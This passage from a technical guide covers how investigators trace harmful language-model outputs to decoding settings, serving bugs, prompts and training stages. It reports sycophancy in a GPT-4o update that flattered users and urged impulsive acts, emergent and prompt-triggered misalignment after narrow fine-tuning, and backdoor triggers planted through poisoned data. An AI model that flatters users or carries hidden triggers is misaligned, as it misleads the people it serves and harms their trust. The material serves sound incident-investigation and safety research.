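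A saved state can leave out something that affects how a run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each with a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies had identical fingerprints and always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, so different tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every discrepancy. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend checking an unedited replay against the original run before testing any edit. None of the discrepancies changed the final result in this experiment, so they may matter less for estimating a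 harm rate than for reconstructing a particular run. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that a company hosts, in which case the investigator has to compare harm rates over many continuations of the edited and unedited histories.

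## Testing the decoding settings and the serving software

The same weights and context can produce harmful outputs at different rates, depending on how the software chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. An investigator can test this step as they would test a line in a prompt, by changing it and keeping everything else fixed.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

A model first gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ and converts them into probabilities:

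$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the unlikely token has a probability of $1/(1+e^3)$, or 4.7%. At 0.5, the gap between the scores doubles to 6 and the probability falls to 0.25%. At 1.5, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability rises to 11.9%. The scores can't be divided by 0, so at a temperature of 0 the software picks the most probable token every time (greedy decoding).

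Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases the software then rescales the probabilities of the tokens in the set $S$ that it kept:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

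These settings can interact. For example, the same two tokens could be sampled with a top-p of 0.95 in software that applies the temperature first, as is common. At a temperature of 1, the likely token has a probability of 95.3%, which exceeds the threshold, so top-p removes the unlikely token. At 1.5, the likely token has a probability of only 88.1%, so top-p keeps the unlikely one, which has a probability of 11.9%. An investigator who varied the temperature with top-p switched off would miss this jump from 0 to 11.9%.

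### Sweeping the settings

The investigator resamples the conversation under the decoding settings used during the incident and under several others, keeping the model version and context unchanged, and compares how often the outputs are harmful.

In the simplified version of the clinic's case, the harmful reply depended on one token. At a temperature of 1, "stop" had a probability of 40% with the new system prompt and 4% with the old one, and "continue" had the rest. The temperature formula gives the other rates:

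| Temperature | Harm rate, new prompt | Harm rate, old prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 11% |

Greedy decoding would have prevented the harm, so the temperature contributed to it. The new prompt also contributed, since it raised the harm rate at every temperature above zero. Lowering the temperature can also increase the harm rate. If the new prompt had given "stop" a probability of 60%, the harm rate would have been 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 100% at 0. A real reply depends on many tokens, so the investigator has to run the model at each setting instead of calculating the result.

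Published results differ on whether a higher temperature makes harm more frequent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a model's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts rose steadily with temperature, from about 5.5% at a temperature of 0. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found little change in the average rate for Llama 2 13B Chat and a clearer rise for the smaller 7B version. In its test of 160 prompts, the average stayed nearly flat as the temperature rose, but fewer prompts had practically no chance of producing a harmful reply. Because a benchmark average can hide such changes, it is more informative to test a range of temperatures on the conversation that went wrong.

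### How stable refusals are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random number generator). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

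| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose labels changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because the models' training left it unclear whether to refuse them. Lower stability did not mean more harm, as full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1.0, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

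### Why bad luck is an incomplete explanation

Almost any reply sampled at a temperature above zero depends partly on chance, but the weights and the context determine its probability. Chance decides which users get a harmful reply. A developer may argue that such a reply was an unlucky draw, but that doesn't explain why it occurs in one conversation in a thousand rather than one in a million. At a million conversations a day, the first rate means about 1,000 harmful replies daily and the second means about one.

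Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The questions, temperature and number of samples were the same for both models, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap between their sampled results. Rewording a question, without intending to attack the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

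Some of the rarest answers flagged as harmful may be the classifier's mistakes. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would make at least one such mistake in 63% of batches of 10,000. When flags are this rare, investigators should read the flagged answers themselves.

Investigators should also check how many times the user tried. If a request produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, 50 attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, and a user who regenerated the answer 50 times may have published only the last one. The repeated attempts are then part of the explanation, even though the harm rate per attempt is still 1%.

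### How many runs it takes

If the harm rate is $r$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss the harm is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of runs needed to see the harm at least once with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

For an output that appears once in 1,000 runs, this is about 3,000 runs. The formula also works in reverse. After $n$ runs without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so no harmful outputs in 100 runs still allows a rate of about 3%. (This is a one-sided limit; a two-sided 95% interval extends to nearly 4%.)

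Comparing two settings takes more runs than detecting a fairly common harm. An investigator needs about 420 runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the clinic's 40% at a temperature of 1 from its 31% at 0.5, at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 at each. Testing many settings also produces false alarms. If an investigator makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level and no setting matters, one will look significant on average, so any setting that stands out needs a fresh set of runs.

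Larsen recommends at least three replies per request for safety benchmarks, because the majority label among three usually matches the majority label in the full set. Three replies are far too few for investigating an incident, where the harmful reply may be rare. If the model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is stable, but 5% of the replies are harmful.

An investigator with access to the model's internals can save runs through importance sampling, which draws replies from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues made such versions by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushed it away from refusing. They then weighted each harmful reply by how much less probable it was in the original model:

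$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of reply $y_i$ under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 150 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is on average 3,000 times less likely to write them. The estimated harm rate is 0.3 / 3,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary resampling would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. The estimate can be wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harm that the original model does.

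### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

This counting can still be necessary with greedy decoding. The software always picks the most probable token, but on a shared server that token can depend on how many other people are using the model.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. This slightly changes the tokens' scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher. The rest of the reply may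 then differ too.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that a server returns exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. A user can still get different answers to the same prompt, because the user doesn't control what other people are asking. Engineers often blame this variation on parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is not the main reason.

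The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which may explain why providers don't use them by default.

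Larsen saw the same effect in refusals. At a temperature of 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The judge was also sometimes inconsistent, giving different labels to identical replies for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen's replies matched.

Changes in batch size rarely turn a refusal into compliance. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to small models alone and in batches, always at a temperature of 0. Ordinary test questions served as a control, to show whether batching affected refusals in particular or answers in general. In the first three models, automatic scoring flagged changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of controls. But Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged changes and judged only 17 to be real, which lowers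 the safety figure to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% before any such correction, and safety results were no more fragile than the controls. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81.

Kadadekar then tested the serving software by rerunning 55 suspicious cases with only the kernels changed. The standard kernels produced 22 changed labels and the batch-invariant ones produced none. This kind of dechallenge also works for other components, such as the compressed weights a provider uses to save memory. For the clinic, batching is unlikely to explain a 40% harm rate, but it can make a replay at temperature zero differ from the original reply even if no one has changed the model.

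### When serving faults look like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the serving software.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

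The second problem began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers.

The third fault was in top-k, where Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

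Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. On 9 September, the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the second bug had also affected another model, Opus 3.

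A fault on a few servers is easy to miss when an investigator averages over all of them. Suppose a harmful output appears in 1% of runs on healthy servers and 20% on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, the overall rate is 1.15%, which is very hard to distinguish from 1%. If 16% do, the overall rate is about 4%. The investigator needs to know which server handled each run and compare the rates by server. Reruns within one session can also mislead, because Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so a hundred reruns could all reach one faulty server or all reach a healthy one.

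In a second episode, comparing products helped narrow the search. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, again reported worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found no fault in the interface through which other companies use the same models, which pointed to the software around the model. The company traced the problem to three changes in that software: a shorter default reasoning time, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from its context, and a system prompt line that limited reply length. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from that line, but when engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line in place.

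### How often configuration is at fault

People who run a model on their own machines also have to configure it, and they often get it wrong. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub. They traced about 45% to the computing environment, such as incompatible software libraries, and 25% to users' configuration and usage errors. Most of the failures were crashes, which nobody would mistake for a harmful answer. The 239 cases of incorrect behaviour, mostly garbled, repetitive or otherwise faulty text, are more relevant:

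| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and usage errors | 70 | 29% |
| Computing environment | 69 | 29% |
| Bugs in the software, including the code that splits text into tokens | 63 | 26% |
| Damaged files, compressed weights and numerical errors | 37 | 15% |

When the output is garbled, these figures are a reason to check the installation before blaming the model. They are little help with harmful content, because the study covers malfunctions, and probably no one would think of a fluent answer telling a patient to stop an anticoagulant as a software bug. Yu and colleagues also left out failures in pretraining, and none of their categories covers a model that runs correctly but learned the wrong behaviour.

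## Separating fine-tuning from pretraining

If a model still produces a harmful output too often when the prompt, settings and software all work as intended, the remaining possible causes are pretraining and fine-tuning. Both change the same weights, so nobody can tell from the finished model alone which of them produced a given behaviour. But developers save checkpoints during training, and an investigator with access to them can run the same conversation on each one and see where the harm rate rises.

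### Comparing checkpoints

Suppose the developer of the clinic's model pretrained it, fine-tuned it on worked examples, and then fine-tuned it on people's choices between pairs of replies, which gave the old version. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that users had rated highly, gave the new one. The investigator runs the patient's conversation on all four checkpoints, always with the clinic's new system prompt, and gets these (invented) harm rates:

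| Checkpoint | Chat format | Rewritten as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | No usable replies | 14% |
| After worked examples | 7% | 9% |
| After choices between replies (old version) | 5% | 6% |
| After user ratings (new version) | 40% | 33% |

The investigator needs the last column because a base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text rather than following instructions. It may respond to a patient's question with three more questions, as if listing them for a website. To get an answer, the investigator has to rewrite the conversation as a document in which an answer would come next, such as the transcript of a clinic's advice line. This changes the context along with the weights, so the investigator runs the rewritten version on every checkpoint to keep the context constant. Here, the harm rate jumps at the last stage in both formats.

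If $r_k$ is the harm rate after stage $k$, the steps between neighbouring checkpoints add up to the total change:

$$r_4 - r_1 = (r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2) + (r_4 - r_3)$$

In the plain-text column, the steps add up to −5 − 3 + 27 = 19 points. Each number is the effect of one stage on a model that had already been through the earlier stages. The same user ratings might have had a smaller effect on a model with different earlier training, so the 27 points may include an interaction between stages.

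In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed traits such as "evil" and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. A chat model can be told to be evil in a system prompt, but they had to adapt their prompts for the base model. They wrote a description of a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and turned a question about a neighbour's lost wallet into a sentence about what Alex would do if he found it.

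At each training checkpoint, Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed a persona vector, the average difference between the model's internal activations when it writes as a character with a given trait and when it writes as the opposite character. Adding this vector to the activations pushes the model towards the trait. A working "evil" vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from these early checkpoints still worked on the finished chat model. The "evil" vector's effect seemed to rise after fine-tuning on worked examples and fell only after training on preferences. They think the rise reflects traits being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. An investigator should therefore be most sceptical of changes measured between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint.

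Measurements of how far a model can be pushed toward harm don't show how often it does harm when nobody pushes it. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a careful nurse or of a confident stranger on a health forum, because its corpus contained both. Fine-tuning makes one voice the default. If users in the clinic's case rated the stranger's answers higher, fine-tuning raised the harm rate, but pretraining may have supplied most of what the stranger says. Comparing checkpoints shows when the behaviour became common, but the model may have had the ability much earlier.

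### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI publicly withdrew a fine-tuning update in April 2025 after it made GPT-4o sycophantic. The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

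Restoring an earlier version is a dechallenge of everything that differs between the two versions. OpenAI describes such updates as new rounds of fine-tuning, presumably on the same pretrained model, so the rollback points to fine-tuning as the cause of the increase in sycophancy. It doesn't show how much sycophancy the older version had, or where that came from. OpenAI also changed the system prompt less than a day before the rollback, so the two withdrawals overlapped, and it published no rates of sycophantic replies for any of the three conditions. With millions of users affected, it had good reason to apply both repairs at once, but it could have run the comparison privately afterwards.

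The rollback removed the whole update, so it could not show which part was responsible. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account later that week, it said the update had combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but called this an early assessment.

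Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. When they tested the changes together, the standard evaluations also looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Testing changes together therefore reveals a harmful interaction only if the tests measure that harm.

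To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI could have retrained the model with each change left out in turn. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs, whereas the clinic's investigator could compare prompts by resampling. OpenAI also saw cases where a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. If they did, the harm would depend on the context as well as on the fine-tune.

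### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can study interactions between training and context more cleanly in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. Rates from different studies are comparable only if they used the same questions.

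The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on sound advice in the same fields. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

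In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier safety training affects how misaligned a model becomes after further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ordinary GPT-4o and a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests on the same bad advice, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. The effect of earlier fine-tuning may therefore depend on the method used in later training.

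Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that the harm may appear only with a particular prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they added a system prompt asking for the answer as Python text. The same prompt produced no misaligned answers from GPT-4o without the fine-tuning. The excess fraction is therefore 100% for the fine-tuning and at least 98% for the prompt.

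The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. Afterward, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip. A checkpoint comparison should therefore use the full context of the incident, because standard test questions might show no rise in misaligned answers at the stage that caused the harm.

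One of these experiments bears on xAI's claim that the fault behind Grok's antisemitic posts was independent of the underlying model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model link the bad behaviour to the prompt and behave well without it. They then tried other system prompts, including one that closely matches two of the three lines xAI blamed for the posts, about not being afraid to offend and reflecting the tone of a post. With that prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers at especially high rates, while GPT-4.1 gave none without fine-tuning or after training on secure code. Grok may differ from GPT-4.1, and the experiment included no hateful threads, but the result shows that the effect of such lines can depend heavily on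 fine-tuning.

Repairing a model with harmless examples may also leave a trigger in place. Wang and colleagues found that 200 such examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers in 0.41% of runs with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The rate is low, so the repair mostly worked, but in a widely used coding assistant it could still mean many harmful replies that the standard questions would miss.

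### Where the tendency comes from

Wang and colleagues argue that, in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning brings out something already in the pretrained model rather than creating the harmful behaviour. They built a sparse autoencoder from GPT-4o's pretraining data. This tool breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. One feature, which they associated with toxic characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features become less active, and that reactivating some of them can restore good behaviour.

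Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Raising a single feature made up to 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. As a control in three of the models, they tested features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted, and these had almost no effect.

Nadaf tested whether the effect needs such directions. Nadaf took a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and, before any narrow fine-tuning, extracted a small group of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking them throughout the fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions did not change the rate. The result is less impressive because the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, which left it nothing to generalise.

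Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that narrowly fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to test questions that were closer to the training data. They measured each question's distance from the average training example in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Telling a model to play a character produced no such pattern, and they reject the idea that the fine-tuned model takes on an evil character. Turning advice into code, or code into advice, changed how close the training examples were to the test questions, and the less effective format gave misalignment rates 52.5% lower on average.

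Both accounts trace the breadth of the misbehaviour to something in the model before the narrow fine-tuning, but it may not come from pretraining. Nadaf's model had already been trained to follow instructions, and Nadaf acknowledges that this leaves the origin of the directions open. Most of the models that Li, Dai and colleagues started from had also had such training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing pretraining itself, and found that the activations of the purely pretrained model could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. This finding and the early "evil" vectors in OLMo-3 make it likely that pretraining contributes. The narrow fine-tuning is also a cause, since training on good examples from the same fields leaves the rate near zero.

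### Tracing an output to training examples

Once a comparison has identified a stage, the next step is to find the responsible examples. The direct method would be to remove each example in turn and retrain, which is hopeless for thousands of examples. Training data attribution estimates the result without retraining. The classic tool is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017. For a training set of $n$ examples, it estimates what would happen if example $z$ had been missing:

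$$\text{change in loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, H^{-1} g_z$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the harmful output's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely output. The gradient $g_{\text{out}}$ lists how much that loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and $g_z$ does the same for the loss on the training example. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the example also made the harmful output more likely. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, moving a weight would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so one example can't shift that weight far. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ therefore reduces that weight's part in the score.

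Suppose a toy model has two weights, and the harmful output has the gradient (2, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. Training example A has the gradient (3, −1), and example B has (1, 2).

$$A: \frac{2 \times 3}{4} + \frac{1 \times (-1)}{1} = 0.5 \qquad B: \frac{2 \times 1}{4} + \frac{1 \times 2}{1} = 2.5$$

B has five times the influence of A. Without the curvature, A would score 5 and B would score 4, and the investigator would suspect the wrong example. In a set of 5,000 examples, removing B would raise the loss by 2.5/5,000 and lower the output's probability by only about 0.05% of its value. Harmful behaviour usually depends on many examples together.

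For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. TracIn and LESS, for example, compare gradients without it. A full gradient still has 7 billion entries, and short training examples tend to have gradients with larger norms than long examples do, which distorts the ranking.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes RepT, a method that avoids gradients over the weights. For each training example, RepT records the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. It also records the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply, which indicates how the activations would have to change to begin that reply. It joins the two into one vector and ranks the examples by how similar their vectors are to that of the harmful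 output.

To test it, they hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones, fine-tuned several models on the mixture, and counted how many of each method's top 100 suspects were harmful. A random list would score 0.05. These are the results for two Llama 2 models in which fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights:

| Method | Time, 7B model | Score, 7B | Time, 70B model | Score, 70B |
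|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 20.1 hours | 0.108 | Out of memory | None |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.5 hours | 0.683 | 5.1 hours | 0.283 |
| LESS | 0.6 hours | 0.851 | 4.8 hours | 0.380 |
| RepT | 0.4 hours | 0.999 | 5.0 hours | 0.985 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights of the 7B model, LESS took 140 hours and RepT took under half an hour. RepT also found nearly all the examples that planted a backdoor (a trigger word that switches on bad behaviour), while every other method did little better than chance. Influence functions did much better at finding factual errors in a set of 1,000 examples. The other methods' scores are unstable, since LESS scored 0.425 on the same model and task in another part of the study.

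The nearly perfect scores are partly due to an easy test. The hidden examples were openly harmful requests mixed in with bland ones, and RepT looks for examples that resemble the harmful output. In a real fine-tuning set, the examples responsible for a harmful output may look nothing like it, as when training on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators. The test also involved only thousands of examples, whereas pretraining uses billions or trillions.

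At that scale, investigators can search for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with open training data. It finds the longest word-for-word passages that an output shares with the corpus, then ranks the matching documents by relevance. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Each step of the search halves the range, so finding a phrase in a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

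Exact matching fails when the model rewords what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace beat a competing method on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind on passages longer than 15, because every new name interrupted the match. A match is also weak evidence of cause, because the model might have written the same words without that training text, especially if they are common.

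### Retraining without the suspected examples

To test whether a list of suspicious examples caused the harmful behavior, the developer repeats the suspected training stage from its starting checkpoint without those examples and measures the harm rate again. As a control, the developer also repeats the stage with the same number of random examples removed, because a smaller training set could change the model by itself.

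Suppose attribution picks out 200 of the 5,000 rated conversations in the clinic's last training stage. The developer trains three models without those 200 conversations and gets harm rates of 8%, 11% and 9%. Three models trained without 200 random conversations have rates of 37%, 41% and 39%. The average is 39% without the random conversations and about 9% without the selected ones, an excess fraction of 76%, so the selected conversations explain most of the harm.

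Each condition needs at least three models, because training involves chance too. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, changing only the random seed. With a system prompt that told them to be funny when roleplaying, some copies never said their name was Hitler and others said so in up to 90% of runs. If a developer retrains only once, the new model may appear fixed just by chance.

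Retraining without the suspect examples can be decisive when the fine-tuning set is small. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 0.53% of harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone, and to 100% when the set also included the 250 harmful examples. Large developers can also branch a second run off an ongoing one, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

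Vetter and colleagues instead added suspected text to see whether the harm appears. The models' own pretraining data are secret, so they searched a million web documents from an open corpus that is probably similar. The documents that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment were stories about villains, domination and manipulation. The researchers rewrote the best matches as answers to questions, keeping their content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on them. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent.

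When Gemma 3 27B was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. New questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0%, so both the themes and the form of the text mattered. The failure of the human-written text does not rule out that it built the features during pretraining, because fine-tuning a finished chat model on 1,000 documents is very different from including them among trillions of tokens at the start. Still, an investigator who relied only on the ranked list would have overestimated what those documents could do by themselves.

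### Locating a mechanism inside the network

With access to the weights, an investigator can also ask which part of the network carries the harm. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, use causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They take two prompts that differ in a word or two, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They run both and record the activations. They then run the harmful prompt again with the activations of one component replaced by those from the harmless run, and compute the indirect effect:

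$$IE(M) = |P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}| - |P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}}|$$

Each $P$ is the set of probabilities for the next token, and $P^*$ is the same set after replacing component $M$. The vertical bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens, which lies between 0 and 2. If replacing $M$ shrinks the difference between the two prompts' probabilities from 1.0 to 0.8, the indirect effect is 0.2, and $M$ carried part of what made the harmful prompt's output different.

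In six small Qwen and Llama models, the largest positive effects came from the layers just before the final one. Within those layers, they came mostly from the blocks that transform each token's representation. The attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had effects near zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that the late layers generate the harmful content and a signal about it that the final layer uses to comply or refuse.

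The measurements are better evidence for where the effect is located than for the claim that it concerns harm. Changing "bomb" to "book" changes the subject as well as the danger, so a component that only represents the subject would also show an effect. In the worked example, replacing a late layer changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of instructions. A control pair with two harmless subjects would show how much of the effect is related to harm.

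Even a perfect map of the mechanism would not show which stage of training produced it, because both stages adjusted every layer of the finished network. Fine-tuning can also redirect a mechanism that it didn't build. Comparing the map across checkpoints helps somewhat. In Llama 3.2 3B, the late blocks had an indirect effect of about 0.01 in the base version and 0.05 in the instruction-trained version. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect was about 0.15 in both versions. This suggests that instruction training strengthened the pattern in Llama and left it roughly unchanged in Qwen. It doesn't show which stage made either model more likely to give a harmful answer, because that requires harm rates from both checkpoints.

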